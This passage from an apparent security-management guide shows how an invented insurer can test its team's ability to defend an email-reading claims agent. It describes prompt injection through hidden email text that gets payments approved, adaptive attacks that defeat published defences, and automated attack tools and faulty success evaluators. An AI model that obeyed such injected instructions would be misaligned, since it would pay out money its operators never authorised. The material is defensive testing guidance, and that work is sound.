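Until somebody does this, an insurer or investor should not convert a maturity level into a probability of a breach. Individual controls are easier to justify because their effect can be shown without a study of maturity scores. For example, if System C cannot pay out more than a fixed total each day, an attacker cannot take more than that total in a day, however well the injection works.

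### Why maturity does not measure competence

An organization could reach a respectable level even if nobody on its staff could recognize a prompt injection. The insurer could hire a consultant to write the missing incident procedures, pay its supplier to improve the logs and assign an owner, and it would then have a good case for a 3 on the SANS incident question. But the procedures start only when somebody notices an attack, and an analyst could read a malicious email, see an ordinary request about a damaged car and miss the white text underneath.

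The SANS question about adversarial testing has a similar weakness. A score of 3 requires basic simulated attacks and a list that matches the organization's defences to techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The insurer might reach that score with an automated scanner and a spreadsheet, even if nobody there could write the email that gets a payment approved. The questionnaire's item on the security team's skills belongs to the Utilize pillar and mainly concerns whether the team can choose, run and check AI tools for defence.

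Maturity models give some attention to people. The Alliance's governance category includes role-specific training. For a 4 on staff training, SANS expects an organization to measure whether the training worked and to have employees who reliably report AI anomalies. Depending on how strict the assessor is, the evidence for that score could be test results or only attendance records.

A company can also score badly when its agent is extremely well protected, for example by two talented engineers who have no written procedures. The low score would still be a useful warning, because the company could lose most of its protection if both engineers resigned. Documented processes and automatic controls are more likely to survive staff changes.

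Defenders of maturity models can also fairly say that an imperfect scale is better than a vague impression. The insurer's head of security believed that everything was logged until a specific requirement led the auditor to check. The twelve categories give managers, lawyers and engineers a common list, so they are less likely to overlook an area, such as supplier assessment, that nobody in the room works on. If the insurer repeats the assessment next year, it can see whether the gaps have closed.

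That comparison is fair only if the insurer keeps the scope, the evidence rules and the version of the model the same. Mogull expects the Alliance's indicators to change as organizations use them, so an apparent improvement could come from an easier indicator. To check for this, the insurer can keep its old evidence and rescore it under the new version. It should also start from the auditor's 2, because comparing with the head of security's 4 would make a year of real improvement look like a decline. Comparisons with other companies are much weaker, because those companies may have scored themselves from memory.

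The insurer's report to the board now has two entries for System C, "incident response: 2" and "adversarial tests: 0". The insurer can raise the first score by finishing the procedures, connecting its logs and naming an owner. Those steps would not raise the second score, because the insurer would still have nobody who has tried to attack the agent.

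## Testing what the team can do

The insurer's scores for its team are based on course records, exercise notes and what people remember doing. A practical test would be better evidence, but it takes days to prepare and may embarrass someone, so a manager may prefer to ask staff to rate their own skills.

### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

Psychologists have compared self-ratings with measured performance in thousands of studies. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) on schoolwork, sport, medicine, jobs and other fields. The average correlation between self-rated ability and performance was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, if both measures follow a bell curve, a manager who picks two employees at random and assumes the one with the higher self-rating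 is better at the job will be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Self-rating probably works badly for LLM security because the tasks are complex and unfamiliar. Self-ratings correlated less with performance on complex tasks (0.20) than on simple ones (0.32), and less on unfamiliar tasks (0.26) than on familiar ones (0.32), though each of these figures comes from only two meta-analyses. Feedback may matter more. The correlation was 0.63 for language skills but 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling whether someone is lying. Zell and Krizan point out that language learners get constant feedback, while people rarely find out whether someone they suspected of lying really was. A security team that has never seen an attack on its agent gets about as little feedback as people trying to detect lies.

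More specific questions help somewhat. Ratings of a specific ability correlated with performance at 0.28, compared with 0.18 for ratings of general ability. In a news release from Iowa State University (2014), Krizan recommended very specific criteria because they leave people less room to interpret an ability in their own favour. "Have you ever got a test email past System C?" is therefore a better question than "How good are you at AI security?"

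These correlations do not show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Kruger and Dunning tested people on humour, grammar and logic in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the best-known study of that question. Participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice their mistakes, and found that training improved participants' insight into their own performance as well as their skill.

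Part of this effect is statistical. On any test, the bottom quarter averages about the 12th percentile and the top quarter about the 88th. If nobody had any self-knowledge and everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 26. The weakest performers would seem the worst at judging themselves, even though everyone was equally ignorant of their own ability. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, found that the difference between low and high scorers disappeared once they removed either this statistical effect or people's general tendency to think themselves better than average.

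In the later paper *Skill and self-knowledge*, the poorest performers were much less confident than the best, which also contradicts the popular idea that the least competent are the most confident. They were still too confident, given that their scores were barely above chance. Critics and defenders of the effect have continued the argument in *The Psychologist*. But if weak performers rate themselves too highly on average, a manager who relies on their ratings will overrate the team, whether the cause is psychological or statistical.

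### What studies of security staff add

There is less evidence on security work, and most of it is weaker. *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022) reports early results from 73 professional developers and 70 students. They estimated how many web applications built by other people had any of five common vulnerabilities, and later answered the same question about their own. Both groups thought their own work was safer than average. The study did not inspect anyone's applications, so some of them may have been right.

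*Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (Blythe and Cavalencia, 2025), published by Immersive, which sells security training, makes a more dramatic comparison. In a survey of 500 security professionals and leaders, 94% expected to be effective in a crisis, but in drills, 187 professionals made the right decisions only 22% of the time. The survey and the drills were separate, so the figures cannot show that confident people performed badly. The drills also simulated ransomware, not an attack on an LLM. The report attributes the 22% to the crisis drills in one place and to a different exercise, with 29 organizations, in another.

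Experience is not a safe substitute for a test either. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared how security professionals and students rate software vulnerabilities. The study suggests that the two groups perform alike when the professionals cannot reuse solutions they already know. An engineer with fifteen years in web security may have no known solution to reuse when an agent starts following instructions from an email.

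### A seeded-flaw exercise

In a seeded-flaw exercise, someone plants known weaknesses in a copy of a system and counts how many the team finds. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports a small version with 146 participants, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of code containing one planted vulnerability. For 80 participants, it was a textbook SQL injection. For the other 66, it was a missing check on a number, which let users gain something by entering a negative value.

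In the first review, 65% found the SQL injection but only 21% found the missing check. (The paper's text says 18%, but its table shows 14 people out of 66.) Braz and colleagues describe the SQL flaw as seven times more likely to be found, which is true of the odds, but in percentages it was about three times as likely. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, so someone who recognizes the famous example may not understand the underlying problem, and an exercise made up of famous examples would overstate that person's ability.

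Braz and colleagues asked people to review code without mentioning security, then told them that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed the vulnerability in their first review, 20 found it after the warning. The warning therefore separates people who can find a flaw but were not looking for one from people who cannot find it. Employers need to know about both groups, because real attacks come without such a warning.

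The insurer can copy this design for System C, its claims agent:

1. Someone outside the security team builds a copy with invented claims, an inbox that outsiders cannot reach, and a payment tool that writes to a file instead of contacting the bank.
2. The copy gets its own passwords. If it used the live ones, a successful attack on the copy could reach the real system.
3. The system's owner gives written permission, with dates and limits, and checks that the model supplier's terms allow the test.
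4. The organizer plants ten flaws of different kinds, plus one harmless fault that any attentive engineer should notice. If most people miss the harmless fault, they probably did not take the task seriously.
5. A colleague who will not take part tries the exercise first, to check that the flaws work and that there are no accidental ones.
6. The team carries out what it believes to be a routine review before release. It then receives a warning and a second chance.
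7. The organizer explains the exercise, deletes the copy and checks that none of the flaws have reached the live system.

Staff should know in advance that such exercises take place during the year and that the results will not affect anyone's pay. They do not need to know the date or the number of flaws.

| Planted flaws | Number | Found in the routine review | Found after the warning | Missed |
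|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated software or exposed passwords | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A gap in the logs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaknesses that appear only when the model reads hostile content | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

*The invented insurer's results.*

The organizer should decide beforehand what counts as finding a flaw. "The permissions look too broad" might get no credit, while naming the permission and showing what an attacker could do with it gets full credit. For flaws in the model's behaviour, the team should also repeat the attack and report how often it works. The organizer should count false alarms too, because a reviewer who calls everything dangerous will find every planted flaw without distinguishing real problems from harmless features.

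The insurer's team found all six ordinary flaws but only one of the four that depended on the model. The team failed the test despite finding seven of the ten flaws, because the agent reads strangers' email all day.

An organization that cannot build a copy can start with a public practice system. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes a deliberately vulnerable group of agents that register suppliers, look for fraud and process invoices. In FinBot, hostile data from one supplier can reach the administrators' agents and other customers' accounts. GitHub offers a deliberately vulnerable assistant called ProdBot. Both are also useful for training, but participants may already have seen the answers, and success on FinBot does not show that anyone understands System C's permissions.

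### How much seven out of ten proves

With only ten flaws, luck has a large effect on the result. A confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For *n* flaws, of which the team finds a share *p*, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the interval is centered on 0.645 and extends 0.248 either side, from about 40% to 89%. The team might find fewer than half of such flaws or almost nine in ten. Even a score of ten out of ten would give an interval of 72% to 100%. If the insurer's team scores nine next year, the interval will be 60% to 98%. That overlaps so much with this year's interval that the improvement could easily be luck.

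The real uncertainty is wider than the interval because two assumptions behind the calculation don't quite hold. The first is that the planted flaws resemble a random sample of the flaws the team will meet, but a person chose them. The second is that finding one flaw does not affect the chance of finding another, but a tester who discovers one excess permission will look for more.

Splitting the results helps show where the weakness lies, but makes each number less precise. Finding one flaw out of four gives an interval of 5% to 70%, so the insurer cannot conclude much about the exact rate. Probably more useful than a more precise rate would be to read the three missed flaws and ask whether anybody on the team could have found them with more time.

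### A rehearsed incident

Responding to an attack takes different skills from finding flaws before release. The simplest way to rehearse a response is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident. CISA led the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, a four-hour session for more than 50 AI experts. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes sample playbooks that a smaller organization could adapt, including one for prompt injection through several channels.

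A discussion can show who believes they are in charge but not whether the off switch works, so the insurer should follow it with a practical exercise on its copy of System C. The facilitator gives the team a claims clerk's complaint about a payment for a car that does not appear in the file. The inbox contains five malicious emails, and the complaint concerns only one. Every message in the exercise includes the word "exercise", an agreed phrase stops the exercise if a real incident begins, and nobody contacts real customers, banks or regulators.

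An observer records:

- how long the team takes to switch off the payment tool, and who had the authority to do it
- whether the team saves the logs and the agent's memory before restarting anything
- how many of the five emails it finds
- what it requires before switching the agent back on

Response time can be converted into money lost. If the attacker gets one €1,000 payment approved every five minutes, a team that needs 90 minutes to find someone with access to the switch loses €18,000 in the meantime. For the restart, CSC recommends bringing features back gradually, with stronger approvals, filters and monitoring. Turning everything back on unchanged leaves the attacker's route open.

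A common way to fail would be to find the email behind the complaint, delete it and close the case. The team might also rerun the email through the agent, see nothing happen and decide it was harmless. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that ordinary incident plans make this mistake more likely, because they are written for systems that behave predictably.

One rehearsal is not enough. In *The evolution of self and hetero-evaluation of repeated high fidelity simulation scenarios*, Capogna, Raccis and colleagues had trainee anaesthetists manage simulated bleeding after childbirth four times. The trainees overrated their performance at first but stopped doing so after two scenarios, and their scores from independent examiners rose throughout. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity, because the emergency was always the same kind. The insurer should therefore change the details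 between rehearsals, for example by starting the next one with a poisoned document instead of an email.

### A threat model with an independent marker

A threat model sets out the likely attackers, the routes they could take and what they would gain. The team's ability to write one is easy to test because nobody has to attack anything. The team gets half a day to write a threat model for System C, using the system's inventory entry. The marker, who had no part in designing the system, writes a separate one before reading the team's. A fraud investigator from the claims department would be a good choice to check the gains, with an engineer from another company or department to check the routes. Both documents describe how to rob the insurer, so access to them should be restricted.

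The case for having an outsider mark the team's test is indirect. The review *Flawed Self-Assessment* concludes that other people sometimes predict a person's performance more accurately than that person does. A colleague who shares the team's assumptions would lack much of this advantage.

The marker can award one point each for a plausible attacker, a complete route through the system, a realistic loss and a way to test whether the attack works. An entry that consists only of "Prompt injection: high risk" would earn almost nothing. A complete entry might name a gang that submits many small false claims, trace the claims' text from the inbox to the payment tool, estimate the loss per day and propose a test with invented claims.

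Two separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many threats both sides missed. Suppose the team lists 12 threats, the marker lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The team found six of the marker's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all threats, the total is 20. The two lists together contain 16 different threats, so about four are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation assumes that every threat is equally easy to find. In practice, both lists will contain the obvious threats, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

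The clearest sign of failure is a threat model that would fit any company's chatbot. Another sign is a list of attack routes that includes none starting with an outsider's email, because System C receives most of its input from such emails.

### Finding an attack in the logs

To test detection, the organizer attacks a copy of the system and mixes the resulting records into several days of ordinary ones, after removing customers' details. Analysts then search for the attack with their usual tools. Some days should contain no attack, because analysts who know there is something to find will search harder and accept weaker evidence.

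The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* recommends recording prompts, the model's activity, the tools it runs and changes to its memory. If the insurer's logs leave these out, even its best analyst cannot pass the test. The organizer should therefore try to prove the attack from the logs alone before giving them to the team. With the insurer's logs, the organizer would be unable to do this, because they still do not connect payments to emails.

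In *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action*, a 2026 SnowFROC conference talk, members of the FinBot community use the practice system to show how three kinds of attack appear in an agent's records. They warn that an agent's outputs can look reasonable while its behaviour is drifting. Analysts therefore need practice in comparing what the user asked for with what the agent did.

The score should include false alarms. Suppose an analyst spots 90% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one email in 1,000 is malicious, then 10,000 emails contain ten attacks. The analyst finds nine of them but also raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. A colleague who finds only seven attacks but raises 20 false alarms may be more useful in practice, because people are more likely to keep reading alarms when more of them are real.

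To get full marks, the analyst must identify the email that started the attack, list the actions that followed and find related messages. An analyst who reports only that "the agent behaved strangely on Tuesday" has detected a problem but hasn't given the incident team enough to act on.

### What a number of attack attempts can show

Once somebody can attack the copy, the insurer will want to know how many failed attempts justify confidence. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3%, because at a rate of 2.95%, all 100 attempts would fail 5% of the time ((1 − 0.0295)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this rate.

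If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Yet in 37% of tests with 100 attempts on the same system, no attempt would succeed.

These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and does not affect the others. Testers often break this assumption without noticing. If the 100 attempts are ten wordings sent ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the tester has effectively made only ten attempts. If none of the ten wordings works, up to 26% of such wordings could still work.

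A real attacker learns from success, which breaks the assumption in a more damaging way. With a constant 1% success rate, 200 emails to System C would produce an average of two payments, for a loss of at most €2,000. But suppose the first success comes on the 100th email, and the attacker then reuses the same trick, which works half the time. The remaining 100 emails would produce an average of 50 more payments, for a total loss of at most €51,000. A defender who is alerted to the first odd payment could prevent most of that loss.

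### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test sends a prepared set of attacks. An adaptive attacker watches what a defence blocks and changes the attack until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured how much difference adapting makes by attacking 12 published defences. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its input or output, and some contain a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

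Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences based on protective instructions, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% on a fixed test to more than 95%. For a defence based on training, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters let through 71% of attacks. One hidden-check defence failed 76% of the time against an automated attacker that had no information about it, and 95% of the time against one that had details of how it worked.

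The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. One good analyst would not necessarily match the participants' combined result, and an analyst's failure to break System C in an afternoon is weak evidence of what many attackers could do over a year.

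The figures are not forecasts for a current product. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, let them see how confident the filter was, which an outsider usually cannot. Models have also become much harder to attack since. The tests still show that a system can have a low attack success rate on a fixed test and a very high one against an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may send much of the insurer's hostile mail.

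A narrower follow-up, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026), tested seven models in an invented ticketing application, using four direct attacks and one indirect one. Protective instructions, including a list of permitted web addresses, stopped all the direct attacks, but the indirect attack still succeeded in some cases when it arrived in data returned by a tool. A team that tested only through the chat window would have declared the application safe. The paper recommends using the application's own code to check the model's actions and restricting what the agent can reach on the network.

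For System C, the insurer should use both kinds of test. A fixed set helps check whether a change has reintroduced an old vulnerability, because its results are comparable from month to month. An adaptive round needs a tester who knows which defences are in place, sees how the copy responds and has several days to keep trying. The organizer records how long the first success takes, then repeats the best attack 50 times to measure its success rate, because an average over all attempts would mostly reflect the tester's early failures.

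An attack should count as successful if the copy's payment file contains a payment that should not be there. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models many researchers use to judge attacks automatically can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. If a good adaptive round produces no successful attack, the insurer can conclude only that this tester did not break the system in the time available.

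### Signs that an exercise flattered the team

An easy exercise can be worse than none, because a good score can seem to support a belief that the exercise didn't test. Participants' satisfaction with their performance is not a useful check. In Immersive's survey, 85% of respondents said their performance in a drill had met or exceeded their expectations. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings made after a task were hardly more accurate than those made before it, with correlations with actual performance of 0.29 and 0.27. A better check is to have each person write down a predicted score beforehand and compare it with their actual score.

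The choice of flaws deserves the most suspicion. A head of security who plants the flaws will tend to choose familiar ones, and the team has probably learned from the same person. Flaws taken from last year's exercise or from a course staff have just finished mainly test memory. A high total like the insurer's, made up of old web flaws, is weak evidence that the team can find flaws in the model.

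Help during the exercise can also inflate a result. A facilitator may answer a question that nobody could answer in a real incident, or extend the deadline because the team is close to finishing. The marker may accept a vague finding after learning what the analyst meant. AI tools are fair to use if the team also has them at work, but the organizer should check that someone on the team can explain what the tool found and notice when it is wrong.

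An exercise that reveals nothing to fix is suspicious, especially if it was the first one. Either the system and the team are unusually good, or the organizer avoided anything difficult. One way to find out is to have someone else design the next exercise, with the previous organizer as a participant.

Who took part in the test can matter as much as the score. If one engineer found five of the insurer's seven flaws, the result reflects that engineer's skill more than the team's. The insurer should run a different version of the test while that engineer is on holiday.

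## Choosing between training, hiring, outside help and a less powerful system

The insurer's team found all the ordinary flaws planted in a copy of System C, the agent that approves payments, but only one of the four that depended on the model. To address this gap, the insurer can train its analysts, hire someone who already has the skill, buy software that runs attacks or pay an outside specialist. It can also give the agent less power, so that the missing skill matters less. Most organizations will need a combination of these measures. Some take an afternoon and others most of a year, so organizations should start with the quick ones.

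| Option | What it fixes | Time before it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove permissions or delay the launch | The damage an attack can do | Hours or days | Manual work, lost convenience |
| Train the team | A skill the team will use again and again | Several months | Staff time |
| Hire a specialist | A skill the organization needs all year | Often six months or more | A salary |
| Use automated tests | Too few attack attempts, and old tests nobody repeats | Days or weeks | Time spent checking the output |
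| Pay an outside specialist | A skill needed soon or rarely, or a lack of independence | Weeks | A fee, and knowledge that leaves with the specialist |

*The times are rough estimates, except for hiring, where the figure comes from SANS.*

### Taking power away from the system

Removing permissions should usually come first, because it works even if nobody on the team understands the attack. The insurer also has the skill to do it, since an engineer has already restricted a test copy of System B, the customer chatbot, to one customer's record. Making the same change to the live chatbot would close its worst gap within days.

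A less powerful system is less convenient. If System C could approve only claims of up to €100, clerks would have to handle the larger ones again. A manager can estimate the cost of delaying a launch. If a new agent would save €5,000 a week in clerks' time, an eight-week delay costs €40,000. A partial launch is often cheaper. The agent could read claims and propose payments for two months while clerks make the decisions. During that time, the team would collect records of normal behaviour to compare with later attacks.

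Six months later, a manager who wants faster claims may also raise the limit without knowing why it was low. The inventory should therefore record the reason for each restriction and name the person who can lift it. An agent that reads no email and approves no payments is safe but useless, so the insurer can restrict it only so far.

### Training the people already there

Training suits work that the team will have to repeat, such as testing an agent whenever its model changes. Time seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. ISC2's *Nearly three-quarters of large organizations increased cybersecurity training budgets* (2026) reports a survey of 995 managers involved in their security team's training. Of these, 73% said their training budgets had grown, but 53% named time or scheduling as the main barrier. SANS similarly found that 60% cited a lack of time because of workload as their greatest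 barrier.

Allowing staff to train doesn't ensure that they have time to do it. In the ISC2 survey, 98% of the managers said that staff could use working hours for professional development, but in ISC2's broader workforce study, only 28% of respondents said their organizations allowed time for it. The samples differ, and both groups could be answering honestly, because a manager may allow training that an analyst with a full queue of alerts never gets round to.

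A training plan therefore has to specify which work will stop. Suppose the insurer gives two of its six security staff one day a week each for training, for 15 weeks. That is 30 working days, or about 7% of the team's time. At €500 a day, plus €6,000 for courses, the plan costs €21,000. If nobody postpones any other work, the two analysts will probably spend those days answering alerts.

In ISC2's survey, 94% of managers felt they were keeping up with new technology or ahead of it, and 86% said their training met changing needs. These are opinions from people who share responsibility for the training, and they don't show that any of their staff can attack an agent. The 77% who reported combining in-house and outside trainers have an approach that suits LLM security well, because an outsider can teach methods of attack but only the insurer's own staff can explain how System C handles a claim.

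There is little evidence that hands-on practice is an effective way to teach attacks. In the second half of their study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag puzzles, with 15 minutes for each. Nearly all the students had solved such puzzles before, and ten specialized in information security. In the first puzzle, they had to feed sentences to a small model until it could sort six products confidently, and 12 succeeded. None succeeded in the second, where they had to corrupt a bakery chatbot's training data so that the chatbot mistook one cookie for something else.

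Only the second puzzle involved an attack, so the result suggests that experience with ordinary hacking puzzles may not transfer quickly. Eight of the 15 students still thought they had enough time. Kakkad and colleagues mainly measured attitudes, and after the puzzles more students agreed that machine learning and security are connected. But the study had no comparison group and didn't test skills later. The chatbot also used older techniques than an LLM, and the attack was data poisoning, not prompt injection. The study supports using puzzles to interest people in the subject, but it doesn't show that puzzles build the skills an employer needs.

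There seems to be no good measurement of how long an experienced tester needs to become competent at attacking agents, so the insurer's 15 weeks is a guess. The insurer can check it by running another seeded-flaw exercise with new flaws, and should not raise the team's score before then.

### Hiring someone who can already do it

Hiring is the slowest option. SANS found that 55% of senior security hires of all kinds take six months or longer, and an LLM specialist is probably harder to find. Competition for senior people is also growing. Coker (2026), in *Hiring for the AI Era*, reports that job ads for senior security posts in the G7 countries rose 65% between October 2025 and March 2026, while those for junior posts rose 5.9%. An employer that starts looking in December 2026 should not count on having a specialist at work before the summer of 2027, and the new employee would then still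 have to learn the company's systems.

A team without the skill will also struggle to recognize it in a candidate. In the SANS survey, 64% of organizations used certifications to validate skills, and 49% used assessments during hiring. For LLM security, a practical assessment is better because the certifications are new. The insurer could pay each candidate to spend half a day attacking its copy of System C. The team could then check the payment file to see whether an attack had worked, even if nobody on the team could have written the malicious email.

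The amount of work matters as much as the price. The insurer's three systems might need 50 days of adversarial testing a year, while a full-time employee works about 220. Unless the specialist also does ordinary security work, the insurer would pay perhaps €110,000 a year for a skill it uses less than a quarter of the time. A company with a dozen agents that change every month could easily justify the same salary. Either company would still depend on one person, who might leave.

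Jon Brandt of ISACA told Coker that organizations advanced in AI could add people, even temporarily, to close gaps in documentation and data governance. Few temporary workers will be able to attack an AI agent, but one who takes over an analyst's paperwork for 15 weeks would give the analyst enough time to train.

### Letting software run the attacks

Automated testing has become good enough to change this decision. *SkillSecurer* (2026) examined add-ons for AI agents, called skills, with known, planted prompt-injection flaws. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each found at least 99% of these flaws. Testing a whole set of add-ons cost about $10 to $32.

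The models also reported flaws that nobody had planted, from 28 for Gemini to 188 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these may be real, so someone has to check them. If each check takes 15 minutes, 188 of them take 47 hours and cost about €2,800 at €60 an hour, far more than the scan. The researchers needed three experts to judge their tool's reports on add-ons that were probably harmless.

Tools that launch attacks are also effective. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes agents that cut red teaming from weeks to hours. It cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts on 30 LLM challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own approach, some of the difference could come from more skilled people choosing to automate, but it is still large enough to make purely manual testing hard to justify.

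*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared an agent called ARTEMIS with human testers on an ordinary network. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for a tester on the average US salary the paper cites. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the humans did. Because it had trouble operating a graphical interface, it also missed a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a Windows machine, which 80% of the humans found. Agents now handle such interfaces much better, so that weakness may have gone, but a tool can still return a list of real but minor findings and leave out the serious one.

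#### Why somebody still has to judge the results

A buyer who compares automated attack tools only by success rate can end up choosing the one that finds fewer distinct flaws, because a high rate can come from repeating one trick. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes two automated searches from earlier work. The search that kept reusing successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct flaws, while the one that kept trying new approaches had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

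AutoPI is meant to avoid this. It has a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, and a model writes an attack of each kind for the given task. A second model examines what the agent did, and the tool uses this feedback to rework the attacks that failed. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90% of the catalogue's broader techniques succeeded at least once. The code is public, so the insurer could connect it to its copy of System C, though this would require a competent programmer.

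A tool that chooses its own methods can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, faking a new turn in the conversation. An analyst reading a report should therefore ask which kinds of attack the tool tried and how many attempts it made. The results also predict losses poorly, because AutoPI has access to the user's task and gets many attempts, while a real attacker may get caught.

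The way a tool recognizes success can also distort its results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two older models. Human reviewers labeled 48 of them, or 4.6%, as successful attacks, while the evaluators' attack success rates for the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 successes, or 5.6%, which is close to the human figure, but 45 of them were false and it missed 35 of the 48 real ones. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that evaluators that search for fixed patterns also make errors when models change how they refuse.

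System C mostly avoids this problem because its payment file shows whether an attack worked. System B still has it, because an attack there succeeds when an answer reveals something it shouldn't, and an evaluator can't distinguish a leak from a legitimate answer without knowing which customer is logged in.

Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* covers a SANS survey in which two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had steered them wrong in the past year. One respondent described treating AI as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks. This works only if someone on the team knows enough to check it. A tool can run thousands of attack attempts for a team that scores 0 on adversarial tests, but it doesn't give the team the judgement to tell which results matter. It can still speed up the analysts' training by letting them study attacks that work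 on their own system.

### When an outside specialist is worth paying for

The choice is clearest when a highly exposed system coincides with a score of 0 on an essential task, as it does for System C. Training would take at least 15 weeks, and the agent would keep paying claims during that time. The insurer has to restrict the agent until the training is done or bring in someone who can test it now.

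A launch date can create the same need. Suppose the insurer plans to let System B change customers' bank details in eight weeks. Training won't be finished by then, so the insurer has to choose between outside help and a later launch. If the specialist isn't free for ten weeks, the only sensible choice is to delay the launch, although managers often treat the date as fixed and the testing as optional.

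A suspected incident is more urgent. The team may be able to switch off the agent but not work out what it did, or whether a poisoned memory will cause trouble when it restarts. A specialist who has investigated other incidents can help. But even a specialist could not recover the link between the insurer's payments and emails, because the system never recorded it.

Sometimes the team has the skill to do an assessment, but the reader of the report needs it to come from someone without a stake in the result. A board may hesitate to accept a clean report on System C from the engineers who built it. An internal auditor may be enough if they have the necessary skill and a different manager from the engineers. A consultant who hopes to sell the insurer a monitoring contract may be less independent than that auditor.

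### What the law requires

Legal duties are the remaining reason, and they are narrower than many sales presentations suggest. For a European insurer, the most relevant law is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of financial companies. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function. Paying claims is very likely such a function, so System C needs a yearly test. The testers must be independent but may be internal or external. The firm must also have procedures to fix the weaknesses that tests reveal and to confirm that each one is fully resolved.

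FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, adds that larger changes, incidents and upgrades should also prompt a test. Replacing the model inside System C would be a larger change.

At least every three years, some firms must go further and carry out a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. A firm that uses its own testers must use external ones for every third test, and the largest banks must always use external testers. Under the European Union's technical standards, a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal, and the active attack must last at least 12 weeks. A team led by the firm's own staff manages the test.

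This duty normally applies to an insurer only if its premiums exceed €1.5 billion a year, it holds more than €10 billion against future claims, and it meets further conditions. The invented insurer collects €500 million a year in premiums, well below the premium threshold. However, authorities can select a smaller firm because of its risks, or excuse a large one.

Meeting these rules would not guarantee a useful test of System C. DORA requires the people who run the threat-led tests to have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. It does not mention language models, so an accredited team could spend 12 weeks testing the insurer's network without sending the agent any test emails.

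The EU's AI Act has a different timetable, which changed in 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains that legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The briefing lists no separate date for outside security testing. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The insurer's lawyers should check whether its claims agent also counts as high-risk, rather than rely on a specialist's sales brochure.

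SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The agreement places no duty on the companies' customers, but they still have to test whatever they have connected to the model.

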